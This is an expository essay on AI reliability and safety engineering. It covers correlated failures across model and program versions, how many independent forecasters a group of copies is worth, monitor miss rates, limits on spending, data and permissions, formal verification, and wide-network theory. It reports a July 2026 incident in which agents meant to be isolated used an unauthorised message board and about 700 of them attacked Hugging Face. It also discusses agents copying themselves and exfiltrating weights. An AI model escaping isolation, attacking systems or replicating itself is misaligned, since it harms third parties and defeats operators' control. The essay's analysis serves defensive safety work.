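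A majority vote among three versions would not help here. On a difficult input, at least two of the three fail half the time, so the vote also fails on 0.5 percent of all inputs. If instead 5 percent of inputs were difficult and a tenth of the versions failed on each, a single version would still fail on 0.5 percent of all inputs, but the vote would fail on only 0.14 percent. Voting makes failure less likely on inputs where fewer than half of the versions fail, and more likely on inputs where more than half fail.

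Littlewood and Miller extended the theory in 1989 to teams that use different methods. If different inputs are difficult for different methods, joint failures can be rarer than the product of the separate failure rates. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes pairs of faults in reactor-protection programs that never caused failures together, because one fault could only turn a correct 0 into a 1 and the other could only turn a correct 1 into a 0. Different designs can therefore fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, but engineers need evidence about the particular designs before they can claim this.

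### The Knight and Leveson experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1985) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass tests on 200 typical inputs and then ran on a million more. Two or more versions failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

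Critics, led by Algirdas Avizienis, an early proponent of N-version programming, objected that the students had worked too casually, the testing was inadequate and the task was too small. About five years later, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that six versions had never failed and that the average version failed on only 7 inputs in 10,000. They had limited the check to 200 inputs to avoid removing the faults they wanted to study. The mistakes of one participant with over ten years of professional experience had caused failures on the same inputs as the mistakes of a student with none.

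Avizienis and his colleagues had also reported that identical faults were rare in their own experiment. Knight and Leveson replied that a vote compares outputs, so failures on the same inputs matter even if the faults differ. In their experiment, apparently unrelated faults in different parts of the programs had caused such failures. They found no evidence that the Avizienis experiment had tested for independence, and a NASA experiment that did test for independence also rejected it. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for their particular program, and their reply is convincing on that point.

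Voting still helped. Groups of three versions failed on average on 0.004 percent of inputs, about one-seventeenth of the rate for a single version. But if the versions had been equally reliable and had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.00015 percent, more than 20 times lower.

Bishop raises a different doubt, that the interceptor task may be close to a worst case. Its program combines many conditions with "or", so the output is "yes" if any one of them holds. A wrong value for one condition makes no difference unless all the others are "no". Suppose the others are all "no" for only 1 percent of inputs. Even if two versions make errors independently, those errors can change the output only on that same 1 percent, so the versions fail together 100 times as often as multiplying their failure rates would predict. Tasks that mask fewer errors gave mixed results. Voting among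 three versions cut the average failure rate about fourfold in the NASA experiment and about thirteenfold in a later flight-control experiment. Diversity usually helps, but nobody could have calculated either figure beforehand.

### Coding agents repeat the experiment

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents. They paired 23 language models with the software that ran them and asked each pair to write one version in each of three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a version that passed 200 tests. They then ran these 48 versions on a million random inputs.

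At least two versions failed on 429 of the same inputs, compared with the 115 expected if versions failed independently. Among the 13 versions written in Pascal, there were 419 shared failures, compared with fewer than three expected.

Most of the faulty versions made the same geometrical mistake when checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in versions from several companies' agents.

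Ron and colleagues still consider the approach worthwhile, because the average number of failures fell from 387 for single versions to 131 for groups of three that voted. The drop is less impressive than it looks, because one version failed 10,469 times, more than all the others combined. Without it, the average for single versions would have been about 173. Voting removes the effect of one very bad version, which is useful because developers may not know which version is bad. A program that failed as often as that one would pass 200 random tests about 12 percent of the time.

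Voting helped much less with the shared mistake. Eighteen versions failed between 100 and 1,000 times each. If all 18 had failed on the same 419 inputs, 31 percent of the groups of three would have contained at least two of the 18, and the average group would have failed 131 times. That is almost exactly the measured average, so nearly all the failures that remained after voting probably came from one shared cluster.

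About 68 percent of the groups never failed, compared with 56 percent of single versions. This is an improvement, but even a million tests without a failure can support only a modest claim about reliability. The experiment also covers only one task, with one attempt from each combination of model, software and language.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used a much wider range of tasks. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 competition problems in five languages, using three styles of prompt. After discarding programs that failed basic tests, the researchers compared how much voting improved reliability with how much it would have improved if failures had been independent:

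effectiveness = actual gain / gain under independence.

On average, a single program solved its problem completely 88 percent of the time. Voting raised this to 90 percent with three programs and 91 percent with five. The effectiveness was 0.43 and 0.44, respectively, so independent failures would have more than doubled the gain. When all the programs came from one model, the effectiveness was only 0.27 and 0.24. Mixing languages helped a little, and changing the prompt made almost no difference.

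Groups of five programs from one model were right more often than groups that mixed models (94 percent versus 91 percent), because the strongest models supplied many of the single-model groups. GPT-OSS, the best model tested, was right 98 percent of the time by itself, and no combination did better. A developer with one clearly better model can therefore make a system less reliable by letting weaker models outvote it.

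Programs that fail different tests may have the same underlying fault, so the pattern of failed tests can greatly overstate how varied the faults are. Nogueira and colleagues examined 34 faulty programs for one problem and found 16 different patterns of failed tests, but most of the programs had the same fault. They used totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged.

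### When models agree on a wrong answer

Many developers use agreement between models as a sign that an answer is correct. This is less reliable when models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Pairs of more accurate models chose the same wrong option more often, even when the models came from different companies.

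Suppose two models are each wrong on 10 percent of such questions, and a program accepts an answer only when they agree. If the errors were independent and each wrong option equally likely, the program would accept a wrong answer on about 0.33 percent of questions. If the models were both wrong on the same 5 percent of questions and gave the same wrong answer on 60 percent of those, it would accept a wrong answer on 3 percent, nine times as often.

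Random choice is not quite a fair baseline for shared errors, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and even people educated separately would tend to choose the same ones. Two good models may also both be marked down for giving the right answer when the official one is wrong. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by estimating how tempting each wrong answer was to other models. Across 38 models and ten sets of questions, most pairs still shared more errors than chance would explain, though the excess was fairly small.

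Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to find pairs of models that share fewer errors. They collected the models' answers to open-ended prompts and measured how much space was saved by compressing two models' texts together instead of separately, which is greater when the texts share more patterns. After they corrected for how often each character appeared, the fifth of pairs whose texts had the least in common showed about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the fifth whose texts had the most. The relationship was weak for individual pairs, so a developer could use it to choose pairs to test, but not to prove that two models are independent.

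Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent failures either. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, so a buyer who chose these two for diversity would have gained little. The researchers knew of no public explanation for the overlap.

It isn't clear whether progress will make shared failures more or less common. In the programming study by Nogueira and colleagues, stronger models' programs failed the same tests as other models' programs less often. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and found that stronger models were more likely to give the same wrong answer. Both results can hold, because two strong models could rarely fail on the same question and still usually give the same wrong answer when they do.

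Shared errors can also distort safety tests in which one model marks another's work. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the marking key and found that this inflated the scores of less accurate models, because the marker counted any mistake it shared with them as correct. The inflation was often larger for models from the marker's own company.

For decisions about people, shared errors can do harm even if each model is reasonably accurate. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each used a language model to rank applicants for the same kind of job and interviewed the top quarter. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 percent would have received no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent received none. Some of these applicants were presumably rejected for good reasons, so error doesn't account for all of the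 difference.

### How many independent models is a group worth?

Suppose N forecasters estimate the same quantity. Each one's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation r. The variance of the average error is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, divided by N²:

[Nσ² + N(N − 1)rσ²] / N² = σ²[1 + (N − 1)r] / N.

If the errors were independent, an average of M forecasters would have variance σ²/M. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasters that the group is worth:

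M = N / [1 + (N − 1)r].

M equals N when r is 0, and equals 1 when r is 1, however many forecasters there are. For any r above 0, M cannot exceed 1/r, so adding forecasters soon stops helping.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) applied this formula to language models. Ten copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model traded in a simulated market, betting on which of two answers to a question was true. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, which makes ten copies worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. By the formula, a million copies would also be worth about 1.4. The market was right 67.6 percent of the time, no better than a single copy working alone (70.2 percent). Increasing the number of copies from 5 to 40 made no clear difference.

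Models from different families had an average correlation of 0.40, so ten of them would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. Assigning the Llama copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, reduced their correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. More random sampling also reduced the correlation, but very high temperatures made the answers worse.

Begin and colleagues traced part of the correlation to fine-tuning on people's or models' preferences between pairs of answers. They compared versions of an open model, Tulu 3, from before and after this stage. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 at 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 at 70 billion. Training models to be helpful may therefore make copies more alike. However, the questions came from a test of common misconceptions, where shared errors are probably more frequent than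 on ordinary questions.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 real events and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula, the three models together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. This probably overstates how dependent the models are, because Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models faced the same outcomes. Two forecasters who always said 50 percent would have a correlation of 1 by this measure, even if they shared no sources of information.

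The effective number describes the accuracy of an average, while a safety case is usually about a rare joint failure. If two models each fail with probability p and their failures have correlation r, then

P(both fail) = p² + rp(1 − p).

With p = 0.001 and r = 0.1, this gives about 1 in 10,000, the same as the beta-factor model with β = 0.1. When p is small, r and β have almost the same effect. Begin and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.70, but on questions that the models got wrong about a third of the time. The correlation could be quite different for failures that occur once in 1,000 attempts, and estimating it there would take a very large number of tests, because joint failures are rarer still.

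### Copies that influence each other

In the cases so far, the copies' failures coincided because the copies share a design. Copies can also fail together because one affects another. If one agent reads a message that another wrote, the writer's mistake becomes part of the reader's input. Engineers likewise distinguish two pumps that fail because of a shared design fault from two pumps that fail because one caught fire and the fire spread to the other.

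In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a test of hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's August report on the incident, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Shared design alone can't explain the agents' behaviour, because they were also reading each other's messages. The other 500 or so did not take part, so agents with much in common don't always act alike. We can't tell from the incident how many would have taken part without the messages.

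Independence would not have been enough to prevent an incident of this kind. Suppose that each of 1,200 isolated agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting an attack. If the agents are independent, the chance that at least one starts an attack is about 70 percent. If they all behave identically, the chance is only 0.1 percent, but any attack involves all 1,200 at once. Independence helps when a system fails only if most of its parts fail, as in a vote. When a single agent can do the damage, running more independent agents makes an incident more likely, and a message board lets the agent that starts it involve the others.

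A safety case that relies on separate agents must therefore show that they are separate. Engineers can inspect a fire wall between two pumps, but agents may communicate through any file, website or database that more than one of them can read and write. Testers can look for such routes before deployment, and operators can watch for unexpected traffic. Both are worth doing because, in the July incident, the people running the test believed the agents were already isolated.

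### Protection of a different kind

Where engineers can't rely on independent software, they often add protection that works in a different way. Canada's CANDU reactors have two differently designed computer systems, each with its own shutdown mechanism. Either can shut the reactor down alone, so the computers don't need to vote. Bishop recommends this kind of system-wide diversity over relying too heavily on several versions of one program, because every version can correctly implement the same mistaken specification.

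A fixed payment limit in the program around an AI agent provides an independent check, because a misleading sentence that fools two language models would not change the limit. A person who must approve each deletion after checking the original records also provides one. The person's check is less independent if they see only a summary that the agent's model wrote.

Developers who use a second model as a monitor can at least measure how often it misses the first model's failures. Suppose the monitor misses 5 percent of harmful actions in a standard test, but 40 percent of the harmful actions that the first model actually takes. If the first model takes a harmful action once in 1,000 tasks, developers who rely on the standard test would expect the monitor to miss one every 20,000 tasks. It would actually miss one every 2,500. To find the correct rate, developers have to test the monitor on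 the first model's own failures, and repeat the test whenever they change either model.

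## Is there a quantity that bounds the harm an AI system can do?

Nobody has found a quantity that limits the harm an AI system can do in the way that stored energy limits the damage from a bursting tank. Operators can usefully cap particular losses, such as the money an agent spends, but each cap covers only one route to harm. A short message sent by another route can lead to much greater harm.

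A quantity can bound harm only if it can be measured, it doesn't grow on its own, and doing more harm takes more of it. The energy in a tank of compressed air meets all three conditions. An inspector can calculate it from the tank's size and pressure gauge reading, it can't increase unless something supplies more, and breaking more walls and windows takes more energy.

### Injury as a transfer of energy

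In 1961 the psychologist James Gibson pointed out that physical injuries come from energy reaching the body, such as motion, heat or electricity. William Haddon, an American physician and road-safety official, turned this observation into a method of prevention. *Energy damage and the Ten Countermeasures Strategies* (Haddon, 1973) set out ten ways to reduce the damage. According to *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage* (Runyan and Baker, 2009), he compared injury to infectious disease, with energy in the place of the germ.

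Most of Haddon's strategies limit how much energy is stored, control its release, or keep people away from it. *Reducing Injuries and Their Results* gives the examples of building slower cars, putting safety catches on guns, and hanging power lines out of reach. The owner of a compressed-air tank can do all three by lowering the pressure, fitting a relief valve, and putting the tank behind a wall.

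Runyan and Baker point out that most of these measures protect people who do nothing to protect themselves. A limit on the store would be similarly attractive for AI because it would hold regardless of what text the model generated or whether anyone was watching.

### The most that a tank can release

Suppose the example tank holds 1 cubic metre of air. Its pressure is 0.9 MPa above the outside pressure, or about 1 MPa in absolute terms. Bubbico and Mazzarotta, in *Analysis and Comparison of Calculation Methods for Physical Explosions of Compressed Gases*, give a widely used equation for the energy of the explosion if such a tank bursts:

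E = (p − p₀)V / (γ − 1).

Here p is the absolute pressure inside, p₀ is the pressure outside, V is the volume, and γ is a property of the gas, about 1.4 for air. For the tank, this gives 900,000 × 1 / 0.4 = 2.25 million joules, or 2.25 megajoules (MJ). The figures in *NCNR Pressure Vessel Stored Energy Limit Calculation*, from the American standards institute NIST, imply about 4.6 MJ per kilogram of TNT, so the tank holds the equivalent of roughly half a kilogram. The total is the same whether a weld splits or a forklift truck punctures the wall.

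The equation gives only a rough estimate, but for this tank the estimate is too high, which is safer than too low. NIST's formula for gases, which accounts for the air cooling as it expands, gives about 1.2 MJ. Bubbico and Mazzarotta write that breaking the vessel and throwing the pieces can take up to half of the energy.

Engineers can also use such formulas to choose a safer test. They often fill a new tank with water before raising the pressure, because water hardly compresses. By NIST's formula for liquids, a cubic metre of water at the same pressure stores about 200 joules, around one ten-thousandth as much as the air.

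Predicting the energy's effects at a particular spot is harder. The distance at which the blast falls to a given pressure grows roughly with the cube root of the energy, so eight times the energy roughly doubles the distance. For a 100-cubic-metre ammonia tank at 11.4 times atmospheric pressure, Bubbico and Mazzarotta compared two common methods of calculating the distance at which the blast falls to 30 kilopascals, a usual threshold for deaths. One gave 51.5 m and the other 23.5 m. Naval Ordnance Laboratory's *Blast and Fragment Hazards From Bursting High Pressure Tanks* (1972) describes tests in which tanks broke into as many as 60 pieces, the fastest moving at about 430 metres per second, and no single weight of TNT matched the blast. Engineers therefore know the total energy much better than its effects, but they can start from the total and add a generous margin.

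### Wrong information and ordinary energy

Leveson (2004), in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, objects that the energy model leaves out accidents caused by lost or incorrect information. This class of accidents is growing as people rely more on computers, and it can involve physical, scientific or financial losses.

One of Leveson's examples is the crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The crew wanted to fly towards a radio beacon called Rozo, which their chart labelled R. A pilot typed R into the flight computer, but the computer used that letter for a different beacon, near Bogotá, and turned the aircraft towards the mountains. She lists seven plausible explanations for the mistake, from the pilots' haste to the lack of an international standard for navigation databases.

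The energy model holds for this crash, since the aircraft could do no more damage than its speed, height and fuel allowed. But the aircraft carried that much energy on every flight, and an airline can't operate without that energy, so to prevent the accident, someone had to correct a one-letter message.

Messages can have large effects because people build machines that respond to small signals with large actions. Suppose an electric valve on the tank needs 10 watts for one second to open. Those 10 joules can release up to 2.25 million joules, or 225,000 times as much. This breaks no law of physics, because the released energy comes from the tank. Similarly, an instruction to pay £100,000,000 is only six digits longer than one to pay £100, and the money comes from an account that someone else filled.

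For a language model, the equivalent of stored energy is therefore everything its text can set off. If the model can reach the internet, that includes whatever can be done through other people's accounts and machines, and anything its readers might do after reading a persuasive message. Nobody can calculate that total the way an engineer adds up the energy in a few tanks.

### Training computation

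Lawmakers have tried using the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. A common estimate of the number of operations is

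C = 6ND,

where N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. For each parameter and token, the computer needs about two operations to run the network and four more to work out how to change the parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10²⁵ operations are enough to train a model with about 290 billion parameters.

Supporters like this measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an inspector can check it against the number of chips and the hours they ran. It also spares small developers, who can't afford that much computation. Computation predicts average loss fairly well when developers use similar methods and data.

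A serious objection to the threshold of 10²⁵ operations is that the same amount of computation can produce very different models. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on most tasks after a similar amount of computation, and better methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability. Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers, which passes on some of the large model's ability with relatively little computation. A specialised biology model could be dangerous far below the threshold. A weaker objection is that nothing special happens at 10²⁵, since the same is true of the exact number chosen for a speed limit. The scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted gives a loss of about 1.841 at the threshold and 1.843 with 10 percent less computation.

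British law also sets a threshold for pressure vessels. Owners of compressed-air systems generally don't need a written scheme of examination if each vessel's pressure in bar multiplied by its volume in litres is less than 250. For the example tank, that product is 9,000. For air, a product of 250 corresponds to about 63,000 joules by the formula above, the equivalent of 14 grams of TNT, so a vessel below the threshold can't do very much damage. No similar calculation converts 10²⁵ operations into a number of deaths or a sum of money.

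Training computation also stops being a useful limit once training ends, because anyone with the parameters can copy them as easily as any other file and improve the model with a little fine-tuning or a better harness. The AI Act allows for some of these problems. The European Commission can change the threshold or add models below it, and a developer can argue that a model above it isn't risky. With these adjustments, the threshold is a reasonable way to decide which models to examine first.

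### Computation at use and measured ability

Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or about 6 × 10¹¹ operations per token for the 290-billion-parameter model. If the developer trained it in 100 days, and the same computers ran it as efficiently as they trained it, they could produce about 2 million tokens a second, enough for 40,000 agents that each write 50 tokens a second.

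A company that controls the computers an AI system runs on can measure and cap how much computation the system uses. The cap would limit any harm that takes a lot of computation, such as sending personal messages to millions of people or searching huge amounts of code for security flaws. But an instruction to transfer money or delete a database might take only 20 tokens, and any cap high enough for the system to be useful would allow that.

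Measured ability is closer to what people worry about. If a model can't write a working attack on a computer system, nobody can use it for that purpose. But testers measure only the ability they manage to bring out, so a score is only a lower bound on what the system can do. A better harness alone can raise a score a great deal, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed. A lack of ability also limits deliberate harm more than accidental harm. The pilot at Cali needed no special skill to send the aircraft the wrong way, and an agent that is bad at arithmetic may be more likely than one that is good at it to pay a supplier ten times too much.

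### Limits that an operator can set

An operator can instead limit the resources an agent may use. Money is the resource that behaves most like energy, because payments conserve it. A bank takes from one account exactly what it adds to another, so an agent with £1,000 in a prepaid account and no way to borrow or earn can't spend more than that. Unlike conservation of energy, this rule holds only as long as the bank's software and staff enforce it. It also limits spending rather than harm, since an agent could spend £50 on web hosting for a fraud that costs other people millions.

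Limits on outgoing data can work well against theft of the model itself. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes. If the machines holding them can send out only 1 gigabyte a day, a thief needs 2,000 days to copy the model, or 500 days after compressing each parameter to half a byte. A busy public service is harder to protect because the limit has to leave room for ordinary answers, which come to nearly 700 gigabytes a day at 2 million tokens a second and about four bytes per token. A limit on volume also doesn't protect a password, which may be only 20 bytes long.

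Permissions are a list rather than a quantity, and their dangers don't add up the way energy does. Two tanks with 2.25 MJ each hold 4.5 MJ in total. But an agent that can both read customers' records and post on a website can leak every record, which it couldn't do with either permission alone. An operator therefore has to consider combinations of permissions, and 20 permissions form 190 pairs. An agent might also persuade a person with wider permissions to act for it.

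An operator can easily count the copies running on its own machines, but it has to count sessions instead of files, because one set of parameters in memory can serve many conversations at once. The number of copies isn't conserved, however, because an agent that obtained its own parameters and enough outside computing power could start another copy. Ten doublings would turn one copy into 1,024.

All these limits also depend on the barrier around the agent, which operators can misjudge, as OpenAI misjudged the isolation of its agents in July 2026. Even so, an operator who combines a small budget, few permissions and a slow connection rules out many accidents without having to predict what the model will write. Each limit covers only one kind of loss, however, and any kind that nobody listed has no limit.

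### What stays constant during training

Neural networks have some conservation laws, but these apply to training. *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023) studies quantities that stay constant during gradient flow, an idealised form of training in which the parameters move continuously in the direction that reduces the loss fastest.

The simplest example is a network with two parameters, a and b, that turns an input x into the output a·b·x. The loss depends on a and b only through their product. If g is the slope of the loss with respect to that product, the chain rule of calculus gives

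da/dt = −gb and db/dt = −ga.

The rate of change of a² − b² is then

2a(−gb) − 2b(−ga) = −2gab + 2gab = 0,

so a² − b² never changes, whatever the training data are. Suppose that a starts at 5 and b at 1, which makes the output 5x and the conserved quantity 24. If the data call for an output of 35x, training ends at a = 7 and b = 5, and 49 − 25 is still 24.

The law does affect how fast the network learns. The product ab changes at the rate −g(a² + b²), and a² + b² is 26 at this starting point. If a and b had both started at √5, the output would also have been 5x, but a² + b² would have been 10, so learning would have begun 2.6 times more slowly.

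But the law doesn't limit what the network can learn to do. Write c for the conserved quantity and p for the product that the data call for. For any c and any p, there are values of a and b that satisfy both a² − b² = c and ab = p. When c is positive, for example,

a² = [c + √(c² + 4p²)] / 2 and b = p/a.

With c = 24, the network could equally well end at an output of 35x, −35x or a million times x.

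*Keep the Momentum* (2024) gives similar laws for larger networks. In one common type of network, the sum of the squares of the parameters leading into each neuron, minus the same sum for those leading out, stays constant. *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* reports that no other independent quantity stays constant in such networks, so researchers are unlikely to find a more useful law of the same kind there. *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (2026) extends the search to newer designs, and again requires each law to hold for any data set. A language model gets its conduct from its data, so a law that holds for any data set reveals little about that conduct. The same law would hold for a model trained to help people and for one trained to defraud them.

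Real training also departs from these laws. If the parameters move in steps of size η, each step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²g², which is slightly less than one for small steps. Weight decay also shrinks the quantity at a known rate. After training, all the parameters are fixed, so knowing that a² − b² is constant adds no information.

### Physical limits on the surrounding hardware

If nothing inside the network limits harm, engineers could try to build a limit into the machines around it. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young (2025) proposes hardware that restricts an agent's speed, force and reach whatever its software does, just as a circuit breaker trips when the current is too high. The framework is still conceptual. If the moving part of a robot's arm weighs 5 kg, it carries about 0.6 joules at 0.5 metres per second and about 63 at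 5 metres per second, so a motor that can't exceed the lower speed limits how hard the arm can hit. The speed limit doesn't limit what happens if the robot is holding a knife or pressing a button.

The speed of light provides another physical limit. If a chip responds to a signal from a trusted station within a thousandth of a second, it can't be more than 150 km away, because light could not make a longer round trip in that time. A government could use this to check that chips stayed in the country, as long as nobody had copied the secret key that each chip uses to sign its responses.

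Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, go much further and propose chips that would run only programs with a mathematical proof that they meet a specification. Drones and DNA synthesisers would check a similar proof before acting. Nobody would need to trust whoever wrote the proof, because even a very capable AI can't prove something false, and checking a proof is easy. One checker they cite is 300 lines long. They compare running a forbidden program on this hardware to building a perpetual motion machine, which the laws of physics rule out. They don't expect language models themselves to pass, because the models' inner workings look "far too messy" to verify easily.

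Critics mostly doubt that a proof about a mathematical model will hold for the real machine. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel objects that physicists might revise the laws on which a proof depends. This seems a minor worry for chips and motors, whose physics is well established. Engineers are more likely to leave something out of their model of the machine. In the Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain memory cells so often that bits flip in neighbouring cells, which the program may have no permission to change. A proof that assumed memory cells don't affect each other would have missed this.

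*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* makes the same point with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check that bugs would not make its landing software fail, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. According to one analysis the article cites, software accounts for only about 20 percent of the risk in Mars missions.

Proving that an action is harmless is even harder. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) calls for a model of the world, a precise definition of safety, and a program that checks one against the other. *Formal Verification is Overrated* replies that this only shifts the difficulty to showing that the model matches the world. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that exactly predicting the effects of a new virus would require simulating a human body of some 36 trillion cells for years.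 A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

A commenter on that article answers that a DNA synthesiser could come with a proof that it will never make certain known pathogens, without anyone having to predict everything a virus might do. That is a much more realistic goal, and it would limit what one dangerous machine can do. But the proof would cover only the sequences of those pathogens, and an AI system might help someone design a different one.

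## Are trained networks predictable in aggregate, as gases are?

Trained networks are partly predictable in aggregate. Researchers can often predict an average over a huge number of parameters or texts, such as the loss, without following each one, much as physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. This helps only a little with safety, because a safety case is mostly about rare outputs, and attackers look for unusual inputs. But statisticians have methods for predicting extremes from small samples, and one of these gives rough forecasts of rare harmful outputs.

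### Why a gas is predictable

A 0.4-litre bottle of air contains about 10²² molecules. Nobody can predict where one of them will be a second from now, but the pressure in the bottle fluctuates too little for any gauge to detect.

Suppose that each of N molecules adds an amount to some total, and that these amounts are independent, with average m and standard deviation s. The total averages Nm. The variances of independent amounts add up, so the total has a standard deviation of s√N. Its relative fluctuation is therefore

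s√N / (Nm) = (s/m) / √N.

A single molecule's kinetic energy typically differs from the average by about 80 percent. The total for 100 molecules fluctuates by about 8 percent, and the total for 10²² molecules by about one part in 10¹¹. Physicists call a quantity self-averaging if its relative fluctuations vanish as the system grows.

A few numbers also fix the state of the gas. In a sealed, insulated bottle, the number of molecules, the volume and the energy stay constant, and nearly every arrangement of molecules that fits them gives the same pressure. An engineer can therefore calculate the pressure from those three numbers instead of 10²².

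The averaging works only if the molecules are nearly independent. If every pair of molecules' contributions had a correlation of just 0.01, the total would fluctuate by about 8 percent however many molecules there were. The errors of copies of a language model can have a correlation of 0.70, so they also average out poorly.

The gas also has to be in a typical state. All the molecules could in theory gather in the left half of the bottle, but even for 100 molecules the chance is only about 1 in 10³⁰, and nobody can put 10²² molecules there one by one. Finally, the question has to be about an average. The pressure on a tank's wall is an average over countless collisions, but the wall may break at its worst crack, and the length of that crack can't be calculated from an average over the steel.

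### Averaging in very wide networks

A network's parameters start out as random numbers, so in a wide network they can average out much as molecules do. Take the very small network that Yang and colleagues used to explain learning rates, with its two lists of n numbers, U and V. In this version, every U and V starts at a random value of size around 1, and the network divides the sum of the products by √n:

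f(x) = (1/√n) Σ VᵢUᵢx.

Suppose the training program wants to raise the output for a training example x₁. It moves each parameter in proportion to the slope of the output at x₁, meaning how much the output there would change if that parameter changed slightly. These moves also change the output at every other input x. To a first approximation, the change at x is proportional to

Θ(x, x₁) = Σ (slope at x) × (slope at x₁),

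where the sum runs over all the parameters. This quantity is the neural tangent kernel, and it measures how strongly training on one input affects another. If Θ(x, x₁) is half of Θ(x₁, x₁), then training that raises the output at x₁ by 6 raises the output at x by 3.

In the small network, the slopes are Vᵢx/√n for each U and Uᵢx/√n for each V, so

Θ(x, x₁) = [(U·U + V·V)/n] × x × x₁.

The bracketed term is an average over the width of the network. If the starting values follow a bell curve, it is about 2, with a relative fluctuation of 1/√n, which is 10 percent at a width of 100 and 1 percent at a width of 10,000. Researchers can therefore calculate the kernel of a very wide network without knowing any of its starting values.

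The kernel is most useful if it stays the same throughout training, and in a wide network of this kind it nearly does. To raise the output at x = 1 by 1 when the width is 10,000, training has to change each parameter by only about 0.005, or half a percent of its typical size, because the effects of all 20,000 changes add up. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, explain that the kernel stays constant in the limit of infinite width, which lets researchers solve the whole course of training exactly.

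But the theory leaves out much of what makes real networks useful. If the parameters barely move, the network's internal representation of its input barely changes either, so it can't learn new features. Researchers call this lazy training. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) notes that the theory often overestimates how many examples a real network needs.

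Networks do learn features in a different limit. If the small network divides its total by n instead of √n, each parameter has to move by about 0.5 to raise the output by 1, whatever the width. Researchers then track the distribution of neurons, as physicists track the density of a gas. Simon and colleagues show the difference in a network of 200 neurons that learns to copy a network of three. When they scaled its output down, its neurons grew and clustered around the directions of the three neurons it was copying. When they scaled the output up, its neurons hardly moved, although the loss still fell.

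This second limit led to maximal update parametrisation, the set of rules that lets developers copy a learning rate from a small model to a large one. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model is close to lazy training, so the kernel from the lazy limit might eventually help developers predict the side effects of fine-tuning.

Many theorists believe that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones, much as a weather model divides a continuous atmosphere into a grid. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and concede that nobody has stated it precisely or proved it. They say it would be disproved if someone found a general benefit of finite size, other than saving computation, that couldn't be achieved any other way.

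### Sharp thresholds in solvable models

Gases and liquids also change abruptly, but at temperatures and pressures that physicists know in advance. Simple learning systems have similar thresholds. In double descent, for example, the error on new data falls as a model grows, rises to a peak, and then falls again. The peak comes roughly where the model first has enough parameters to fit its training data perfectly.

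For the simplest case, fitting a straight-line relationship to M noisy examples with P adjustable parameters, statisticians can calculate the extra error that the noise causes. If the inputs are independent and follow a bell curve, and the noise has variance σ², the extra error is

σ²P / (M − P − 1) when P is below M − 1, and σ²M / (P − M − 1) when P is above M + 1.

With 100 examples and σ² = 1, the extra error is about 1 with 50 parameters, 24 with 95, 25 with 105, and 1 again with 200. Near the peak, the data barely determine the parameters, so a little noise can change them a lot. Huang and Deng compare this threshold to a phase transition. Experimenters see similar peaks in deep networks, but theorists can't yet fully describe them.

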